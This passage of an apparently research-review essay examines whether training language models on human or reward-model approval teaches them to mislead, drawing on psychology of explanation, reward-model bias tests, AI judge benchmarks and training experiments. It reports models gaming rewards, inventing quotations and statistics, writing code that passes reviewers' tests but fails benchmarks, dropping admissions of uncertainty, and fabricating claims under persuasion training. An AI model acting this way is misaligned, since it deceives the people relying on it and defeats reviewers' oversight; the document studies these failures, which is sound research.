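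The engineer's question has this last structure, because either deposits or sintering alone could have produced the single effect, a falling reaction rate. Lay readers might then find "coke and sintering" more satisfying than "coke", even with no more evidence for it. In the experiment, specifying how common the causes were and how reliably they produced the effect weakened the preference for simplicity and sometimes reversed the preference for complexity.

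Most of these experiments used bare lists of causes, but *Inside Ockham's Razor* cites a 2023 study by Zemla and colleagues in which information about mechanisms weakened the preference for simple explanations or strengthened the preference for complex ones. A model rewarded by readers like these would therefore earn the most approval by adjusting the number of causes to the question rather than always naming just one.

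### Stories that hang together

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, because the shorter claim is true whenever the longer one is. People sometimes judge the more detailed claim to be more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Lombrozo recounts an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), who asked people how probable it was that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability when the question described the break as following a Soviet invasion of Poland. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the two events together easier to believe than the break alone, even though they were less probable.

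The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a mechanism. If an explanation has five steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are right, the probability that all five are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%.

A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one plausible, and may conclude that the whole explanation is about as likely to be true as any single step. Adding a sixth step of the same kind lowers the probability that the whole explanation is true to 26%, although the step may fill a gap and make the explanation more convincing.

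An explanation isn't flawed just because it has a long causal chain. Any mechanistic explanation is less probable than the bare causal claim it contains. For example, a full account of how smoking produces a tumour is less certain than the fact that smoking causes cancer. The chain may still be more probable than any rival chain, and people can test its details, but it is a mistake to treat those details as evidence before anyone has tested them.

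Coherence can affect even jury decisions. Lombrozo cites experiments in which the jury's decision depended on whether the witnesses appeared in a random order or in one that followed a causal story. A model could have a similar effect on a reviewer by arranging the same observations to follow a causal story.

An analogy might also raise belief in an explanation without making it more accurate. Comparing coke to soot in a chimney makes a blocked catalyst easy to picture, even if the catalyst actually failed because its particles merged. The experiments on simplicity and technical vocabulary did not vary analogies, so they don't show whether analogies have this effect.

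### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments on technical vocabulary concern neuroscience. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. For the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, the good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants saw versions that added a reference to brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry. Neuroscientists had agreed that the added material explained nothing.

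Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, summarize the results for the three groups that took part. All three rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, but not among 48 neuroscience experts. The experts also found good explanations less satisfying with irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

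Väth and colleagues then ran their own version online with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to 51 postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Adding irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. This time, it lowered experts' ratings of bad explanations.

The same researchers had also used one of the 18 findings as a classroom exercise between 2008 and 2022, with 887 biology and biochemistry students. On a scale from −2 to 2, adding neuroscience lowered the students' rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and made little difference to their rating of the bad one (−0.04 without and 0.07 with). A result from one class or one example can easily mislead. The classroom results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students, and ratings in the online study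 varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations.

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024), which found that the effect on lay people was mild. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), a study of 322 people, found that longer explanations were more satisfying and that irrelevant neuroscience increased satisfaction independently of length.

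The evidence that brain images unduly influence people is weaker. In *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, Farah and Hook reviewed the two studies usually cited for this effect, along with later research, and found little support for it.

For other sciences, the evidence conflicts. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes the team's earlier study, in which irrelevant language from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biology explanation, made explanations more appealing across several fields. It also cites a study in which bogus mathematics raised people's ratings of abstracts in biology and social science, and another in which people preferred explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. But *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues,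 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, some with the original materials, that did not reproduce the effect of language from a more basic science. It suggests that this effect may be weaker than previously thought and may be changing over time.

A model that adds "appealing chemical detail" to a story about coke resembles the experiments on adding more basic science to an explanation more closely than it resembles the neuroscience experiments. The basic-science experiments are the ones that have failed to replicate.

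### Why these habits often serve people well

It would be a mistake to treat all of this as a catalogue of errors. Take three independent causes that are each present with probability p, where one cause produces both effects and the other two produce one each. The odds in favour of the single cause, with the other two absent, are

p(1 − p)² / p²(1 − p) = (1 − p)/p.

If each cause is present in 5% of cases, the single cause is 19 times as likely as the pair. At 20% it is four times as likely, the same as the starting odds that Lombrozo's students used. The preference for a single cause leads to the wrong answer when causes are common, as with the clock faults at 80%. Most diseases and mechanical faults are rare, so someone who guesses "one cause" without knowing the frequencies will often be right. The students erred by still favouring the single cause after receiving frequencies that made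 the pair more likely.

Another reason to value simplicity is statistical. As Lombrozo notes, a complex hypothesis can fit accidental features of the data it was built on and then predict new data badly. To reduce this risk, several formal methods for choosing between models favor simpler hypotheses unless the data support a more complex one strongly enough.

People also seem to rely less on simplicity when they are given the relevant probabilities. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) had people estimate how common each diagnosis was and how reliably it would produce the symptoms. Even after the researchers adjusted for those estimates, people rated the simple diagnosis about 28 points more probable on a 100-point scale. When the researchers gave both figures to a second group of 233 people, the gap fell to 13 points. They describe this as a fairly sophisticated use of simplicity that might reduce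 errors when probabilities are hard to compute, but caution that simplicity's reliability as a guide to truth probably varies dramatically between situations.

When people rated how satisfying the explanations were, the gap was about 28 points if they made their own estimates and only slightly smaller, at 24, if they were given the figures. Training on approval may be closer to asking reviewers how satisfying an answer is, since they usually say which answer is better, not how probable each one is. If so, giving reviewers the relevant frequencies would help less unless they were also asked to judge probability.

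People still preferred good explanations to bad ones in the research on language from more basic sciences. "The good ones are always better than the bad," Weisberg told Penn Today, adding that the extra language gave only a small boost. Expecting a more basic science to help is also reasonable. In the 2018 study, Weisberg and colleagues asked 82 people which methods would help scientists investigate various questions. People mostly chose methods from the same field or the next more basic one, and the researchers judged that participants had a fairly well-calibrated sense of how the sciences relate.

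These defences are based on explanations that people write for ordinary purposes, among which the simple and coherent ones may well be true more often. If a model can explain any claim simply and coherently, those qualities become much weaker evidence that an explanation is true, for the reason Kamitani and Shirakawa gave about polish in general. The psychology experiments don't measure how much weaker, because the experimenters wrote a fixed set of explanations and never revised them in response to readers' ratings.

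### What experts resist

The clearest finding about experts is that they resist irrelevant neuroscience, since both the 2008 experiment and the 2024 replication found this. But those experts were judging vocabulary from their own field. A chemist reviewing a biological mechanism may judge it more like a lay reader would, and scientists often have to judge work outside their speciality.

Professionals also commit the conjunction fallacy. Most of the people who gave Tversky and Kahneman estimates about the Soviet Union were professional forecasters and planners, so the extra plausibility of a good story misled people whose job was to estimate probabilities.

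The experiments on simplicity were mostly on lay people. Lombrozo tested students, and the later studies recruited adults online. All the studies used invented diseases or similar puzzles on which nobody could be an expert. Lombrozo's students largely dropped their preference for simpler explanations when they received a figure they otherwise had to work out. A chemist who knows how often copper catalysts sinter already has that kind of figure, so specialists may do better on familiar questions. They would have no such figure for a newly proposed mechanism.

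People who see through jargon can still fail to recognize a bad explanation. In the 2024 online study, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3, and the gap did not widen significantly with expertise. Some experts with years in academia gave a rating of 2 or 3 to a sentence that merely repeated the finding. Väth and colleagues suggest that expertise can create an illusion of competence, in which experts believe they understand a topic more deeply than they do.

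Experts did better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six scientific fields and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, with wide variation. If the ratings roughly followed bell curves, and a reviewer accepted anything above zero, these experts would accept about 84% of the good explanations and 37% of the bad ones. That gives acceptance a likelihood ratio of only a little over 2, even though the bad explanations had faults visible in the text. A false mechanism may have no visible fault, which leaves readers who cannot test it with less evidence to judge it by.

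## Tests of what reward models and AI judges prefer

Human reviewers make the original comparisons, but a reward model or an AI judge usually assigns the reward during training. That model may have copied the reviewers' preferences, exaggerated them or developed others, so experiments on people can't establish what it rewards. Such models are much easier to test than people, because a researcher can change one word of an answer, score both versions, and repeat this for thousands of answers. These tests bear mainly on the first of the three claims, that approval training creates an incentive to mislead.

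### Changing one feature and scoring again

Suppose a reward model scores two replies to the engineer, "Coke has probably blocked the active sites" and "Coke has certainly blocked the active sites". Both name the same cause, but the rate curve doesn't justify the certainty in the second. If the second scores higher, the reward model is rewarding confidence alone.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests guesses about which feature made a reward model score one answer higher than another. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, leaving everything else as unchanged as possible. If the guess is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. Requiring both results guards against a rewriting model that improves whatever it edits, since that would raise both scores. He and colleagues describe an earlier method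 by Reber and colleagues that deals with the same problem by rewriting texts twice, so that the versions being compared both contain the kinds of changes the rewriting model tends to make.

The edits can also test explanations. He and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explain why three reward models had preferred particular answers. GPT-4o was given both answers and told which had won. Adding the feature it named raised the score 46–50% of the time, depending on the reward model, and only 35–38% of its explanations passed both tests, with the score rising when the feature was added and falling when it was removed. Many of the explanations that failed sounded reasonable, though clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, because it is hard to remove one feature from a finished answer without disturbing another.

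He and colleagues then trained small open models (4 to 12 billion parameters) to prefer explanations that had passed both edits over ones that had not. The trained models' explanations passed both 38–48% of the time. This was also preference training, but the preferences came from test results.

Confidence is the feature that matters most for the engineer. Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models tend to favour answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. *One Bias After Another* (Daniel Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined a more damaging version, in which correct answers lose reward for hedging and wrong ones gain it for sounding sure. Confidence is often a reasonable cue, since people who know a subject well tend to be surer of their answers. But when the data fit two mechanisms equally well, a correct answer has to hedge, and a reward model with this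 bias will score it lower.

A preference for longer answers is another familiar bias, and it is partly reasonable because longer answers often contain more useful information. Developers have written many corrections for it.

### Removing one bias can feed another

A common kind of correction treats the reward model's score as a weighted sum of features plus a remainder. The developer estimates the weight on length from a set of test answers and subtracts that term:

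corrected score = score − (weight on length × length).

The formula guarantees that the corrected score no longer depends on length in this sense on those test answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction can still fail once training begins, because the model may exploit other features that the reward model overvalues.

In an invented example, a model starts out equally likely to give three answers. The reward model gives every answer one point for being on topic, and adds two points for length and one for confidence. The model trains at β = 1, using the formula from the discussion of how training moves probability, first on the original scores and then on scores without the two points for length.

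| Answer | Original score | Share after training | Corrected score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | 3 | 67% | 1 | 21% |
| Short and confident | 2 | 24% | 2 | 58% |
| Short and cautious | 1 | 9% | 1 | 21% |

The correction leaves the reward for confidence at one point, but it more than doubles the confident answer's share because the long, cautious answer no longer outscores it. A developer who checked only length would see long answers fall from 67% to 21% and think the correction had worked.

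Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. They trained Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a public reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds.

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. The model also expressed more confidence, while its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a collection of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

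Training against this reward model without the length penalty did not make the model overconfident or less accurate, but the comparison does not establish why the penalty had those effects. Lamparth and colleagues think the model expressed more confidence because it could no longer gain reward from longer answers, but short answers also leave less room for qualifications and reasoning. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, and it asked for facts, not mechanisms.

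Developers usually check a bias correction on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the model towards answers that the set may hardly contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that three outcomes can look identical on the fixed set: the correction worked, it moved the bias to another feature, or it went too far and made answers worse. No score computed on that set can distinguish them, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved, though the corrections may still have worked.

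To tell whether a corrected reward makes a model more accurate or just replaces one flaw with another, developers have to check the answers the model gives after optimizing that reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For example, a developer who penalized needless chemistry in explanations of catalyst decay would have to find out whether the trained model had become more accurate or had just switched to bolder claims.

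### AI judges of research proposals

An AI judge can be instructed to ignore polish and look for errors. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts on the same proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, accepted every proposal that the experts rated high in soundness and 94.6% of those they rated low, for a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Kamitani and Shirakawa's hypothetical judge, who asks only whether an image looks realistic, had the same ratio.

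The model did better with an "aggressive" prompt, catching 55.6% of the bad proposals, though it recognized only 74.4% of the good ones. It therefore approved good proposals about 1.7 times as often as bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, the model's approval raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to 51% with the standard prompt, and to only 63% with the aggressive one.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested much stronger models on proposals for AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

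Before discussion, two experts preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Their discussions showed that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, 23% because the experts expected different empirical results, and 21% because they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

For their answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the key 77% of the time, using comparisons in which different people may have scored the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

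The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is only narrowly better than guessing, and no other model was clearly better than chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

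One cause of the errors resembles the bias that the theory of approval training predicts. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and the scoring instructions told both the researchers and the models not to concentrate on how well the proposal answered it. Even so, the models' written justifications suggested that the question had driven their choice in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

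Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 different-question pairs right. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is worse than chance, though 18 pairs is a very small sample. A judge can easily see from a text how well it responds to a question, but not how valuable the research is. A judge that relies on the first might also mark down the reply that tells the engineer the curve cannot identify the cause.

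Swapping the order in which a model read the two proposals changed the probability it gave to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes tended to score worse.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made a serious effort. Researchers spent an average of ten minutes per proposal (90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for each batch of 15), and Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. The answer key may therefore reflect experts' quick impressions more than their considered opinions. Reviewers who compare answers for approval training may well work just as fast.

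### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A language model can serve as a judge without giving an opinion. It assigns a probability to every token of a text, given what came before, and these probabilities can be used to rank hypotheses. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) tried this on 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper they had the background, the research question, the hypothesis the researchers pursued, and 15 plausible but incorrect alternatives.

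They gave an open model the background and the question, followed by one hypothesis at a time, and computed

score = average of −log P(token | preceding text) over the tokens of the hypothesis.

Each model's choice was the hypothesis with the lowest score, meaning the one least surprising to that model. Across seven open models, the choice was correct for 33% of the papers, compared with 6% for random guessing. When the researchers instead showed GPT-5 all 16 hypotheses and asked for the five most plausible, its first choice was correct for 16.6% of the papers. Its five choices included the correct hypothesis for 42%, compared with 31% by chance.

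The study did not compare any model's probabilities with the same model's rankings, so it does not show that a model's probabilities are more accurate than its stated rankings. The probabilities came from open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, and the rankings came from GPT-5, whose probabilities are not public. Rajwal and colleagues also tried only one prompt on GPT-5. The gap varied a good deal by field. In Earth science, GPT-5 was right for 5% of the papers and the open models for 42%, while in physics they did about equally well.

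The more serious doubt is that the probabilities may reflect how well a hypothesis is written. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that these may read better than the alternatives. Memorization seems a less likely explanation, since some of the best results came from models whose training data ended before the papers appeared. If fluency explains even part of the success, this score would be a poor reward for mechanistic explanations. A model could raise it by writing familiar text to which another language model assigns a high probability, such as the coke explanation for a slowing catalyst.

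### Disagreeing with experts and being wrong

A model that disagrees with experts may be right. Nobody carried out the research proposed in all 92 pairs of the safety benchmark to see which proposal was better. Suppose the experts' answer key is right on 80% of pairs. A judge that was always right would then match the key on only 80% of them. A judge that matched it on 60% would be right on about 67% if its errors were unrelated to the experts' errors (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.6), and on fewer if it tended to make the same errors. The same uncertainty applies to AI judges' weak agreement with 5,259 scientists in a survey about AI-generated hypotheses.

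An AI judge's agreement with people can be just as misleading. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of why a system had recommended a film. The models ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order to the people, but their ratings often differed. Neither group reliably noticed false statements in the explanations. The six rating questions covered qualities such as satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness, but not accuracy.

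A developer who validated an AI judge by how often it agreed with these people would not have discovered that it overlooks falsehoods, because the people overlooked them too. Similarly, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers of whole papers sometimes accept fabricated research.

### Simplicity, coherence and analogy

Researchers testing reward models usually vary the length, confidence and style of a response, and how far it agrees with the user. Of these, unwarranted confidence is the closest to a false mechanistic explanation. The theory of neat but false mechanisms is mostly about other features: few causes, a coherent story and perhaps a vivid analogy. Evidence that a reward model overrates length or confidence does not show that it overrates these other features.

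Lombrozo's alien diseases would make a good test of whether reward models prefer simpler explanations, because the disease frequencies determine how probable each diagnosis is. A researcher could give a reward model the frequencies and two diagnoses, one a single disease and the other a pair, and see how much more common the pair has to be before the two score equally. Her students favoured the single disease by about 4 to 1 beyond what the frequencies justified. A reward model with the same bias would score the single disease about 1.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 4) when the two diagnoses are equally probable.

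Coherence is harder to isolate, because deleting a step from a causal chain also changes what the explanation claims. Researchers can avoid this by putting the same observations in a different order, as in the experiments on juries. To test for a preference for analogies, they could add or delete the comparison of coke to soot in a chimney. The method of He and colleagues might also detect such preferences without researchers specifying them in advance, because it proposes features from the differences between answers instead of using a fixed list.

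Each of these tests would need cases where the neater explanation is known to be wrong or less probable, as well as cases where it is right. When a reward model is given no frequencies, favouring the single disease is reasonable, and a person would do the same.

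## Training experiments on whether optimizing for approval teaches models to mislead

To test whether approval training makes models more misleading, researchers need reviewers to judge a model's answers from before and after training, and a separate record of which answers are correct.

Some of the earliest evidence concerned sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw a model update in 2025. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing answers tended to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that optimizing for a model of those preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable at the expense of truthfulness.

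Shapira and colleagues later found a similar effect when they tested their theorems. On questions where reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user, picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool produced more sycophancy. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how eight existing models, without further training, responded when a user disputed their answers. The models gave in more often when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. They were less easily swayed when they compared the two answers side by side, as many AI judges do.

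A sycophantic model has an advantage because the user has already revealed which answer will please them. A model that gives a false explanation for why a catalyst is slowing down has to persuade a reviewer who may not have expressed an opinion.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this harder case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They looked for what they call unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing reviewers of wrong answers even though its developers didn't intend it to.

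One task was reading comprehension. The model received a question about a story or article of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. The other task was to write a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model against two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The other was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in this kind of reading task. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, much as reviewers in a pilot study had checked each program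 by writing two or three simple tests. The test-based reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage on screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

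| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward model. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls the contrast between this drop and the rise in approval a "performance illusion". With the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong more than half the time.

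These figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly a reviewer's acceptance indicated that an answer was correct. With the general reward model, the share of correct answers was about half before and after training, so reviewers must have accepted about 65% of correct answers before training and 74% after. Reviewers were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one before training, but only about 1.05 times as likely after. The estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues measured the false-acceptance rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

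Between 71% and 90% of the reviewers, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's output, so a few gullible reviewers cannot explain the result. Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

Both the trained and untrained models invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained model supplied quotations full of economic statistics, and a reviewer gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for its choice. The trained model's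 errors about cause and effect were also harder to spot.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote. In one case, its program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. The trained model's code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers look for first.

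As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the false-acceptance rate increased much less than it did with the flawed rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than the training method itself, caused most of the effect. In the reading task, reviewers often chose "unsure" for these models' answers, because the models had not been trained to make their arguments convincing.

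### What the reward model could not see

In a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how typical this training was. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to the experiment. They first reproduced part of the reading result, in which the general reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, and then examined the code.

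During training, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

The model in training also saw too little of each passage, because the code cut passages off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set were not. On most questions, the model in training could only guess and then defend its guess. In the reruns, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

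Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training, giving full passages to both the model and the general reward model. These passages were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before answering, and changed the prompts to mark whether each quotation matched the passage. Accuracy rose from about half to more than 70%, and the reward rose with it. The model was no longer reward hacking, or raising its reward without improving at the task.

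Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts under the original conditions, in which the reward model did not see the passage and the model in training saw a shortened version. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounted for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not return, which suggests that the original result depended on the older model or the older prompts as well as on the missing information. They did not separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts.

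The reanalysis tested for reward hacking by checking whether accuracy fell as the reward rose. That test would miss a model whose arguments became more convincing while its accuracy stayed level, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Detecting this requires human reviewers, and the reanalysis had none. It also repeated the training in only one of the three settings, and changed the model, the prompts and the treatment of quotations at the same time. The treatment of quotations matters because marking them exposes invented evidence, one of the main tactics in the original study.

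The improvement in accuracy would still leave readers believing far fewer falsehoods, even if wrong answers remained just as convincing. Suppose reviewers accepted 74% of the new model's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, as in the original study with the general reward model. With 72% of answers correct, about 27% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 49% when only half are correct. In both cases, approval would be almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

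The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### The reply, and what survives

In a reply published with the reanalysis, Wen and colleagues defended the flaws in the rewards as part of the design. They wanted to imitate flawed supervision, and they withheld the passage from the reward model because real reviewers often lack the time to check a long text. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies without the largest budgets may still do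 this. They acknowledged that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

The reply is more convincing about intentions than about realism. A reviewer with three minutes and a long passage can at least search for a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. Earlier experiments that withheld the passage from judges gave them other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. Reviewers' limited time also does not explain why the model itself sees only a tenth of the text.

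Readers of the paper also had little chance to notice this. An appendix table does not list the passage among the reward model's inputs, but it does not list it for the model being trained either, and that model did receive part of the passage.

The reading result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary approval training, in which developers try to give both models the information they need. The human measurements remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Those models learned to get high scores from a reward model that had never seen the passage, and their wrong answers then convinced more people who could read it. The programming result is less affected, but it concerns a reward for passing two easy tests, not one learned from human approval.

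The reading experiment has a flaw that makes it unlike ordinary training, but the same flaw may make it more like explaining something that nobody can test. If neither the engineer nor the model knows the catalyst's particle sizes, the engineer, like the reward model, cannot check the explanation against the truth, and the model cannot work out the right answer. If training under those conditions produces persuasive guesses about stories, it might also produce persuasive guesses about mechanisms.

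No experiment has confirmed this inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The reading task forced the model to choose an answer, whereas a model can tell the engineer that the curve is inconclusive. Chemists also know which mechanisms are common, while a reward model judging an unfamiliar story lacks that kind of background knowledge. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the passages from a newer model, its accuracy did not fall, though nobody measured how convincing its arguments had become.

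### When the model does not know

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants that could admit they didn't know something. The models came from the *RLHS* project, which had trained them for users' immediate satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but could see only the prices. Depending on the case, the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it didn't, or had no information. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the user.

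When the assistant had no information about the feature, training raised the share of answers claiming it was present from 20.9% to 84.5%, and answers that left the matter uncertain fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the assistant knew the feature was absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The odds of claiming the feature was present grew about 21-fold when the assistant had no information and 16-fold when it knew the feature was absent, a statistically significant difference.

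Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as true, using the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Training changed these estimates much less than it changed what the model told the user, so it had mainly weakened the link between the two.

This experiment is the closest evidence for the inference about untestable mechanisms, because the user couldn't check the feature and the assistant often couldn't either. The model learned to stop admitting uncertainty, which is like no longer saying "the curve fits both mechanisms". But a shopper who wants a cheap product with an 8K screen hopes to hear that it has one, while an engineer may have no preference between coke and sintering as the cause. The models were also small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and their training rewarded user satisfaction before the user had tried the product. Reviewers asked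 to judge accuracy might penalize an unsupported claim.

### Rewarding persuasion itself

Researchers have also rewarded models directly for changing minds. These experiments show what a model might learn if reviewers judged it only on how convincing it was.

The largest training experiment with real people is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and increased the number of factual claims they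 made. The persuasion gain for leading commercial models was about 0.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. But the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy across the 466,769 claims they checked. Readers who take many specific facts as a sign of care could therefore be misled, and a mechanistic explanation has room for many such facts.

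El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful.

The sharp rise in fabricated claims mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, the most detailed study of how such training leads to fabrication. Each of its persuasion games used the records of a criminal trial held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model acted as the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and had three turns to persuade a larger model acting as a juror. The reward was

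juror's final belief in guilt − initial belief + 0.1 × score for correct formatting.

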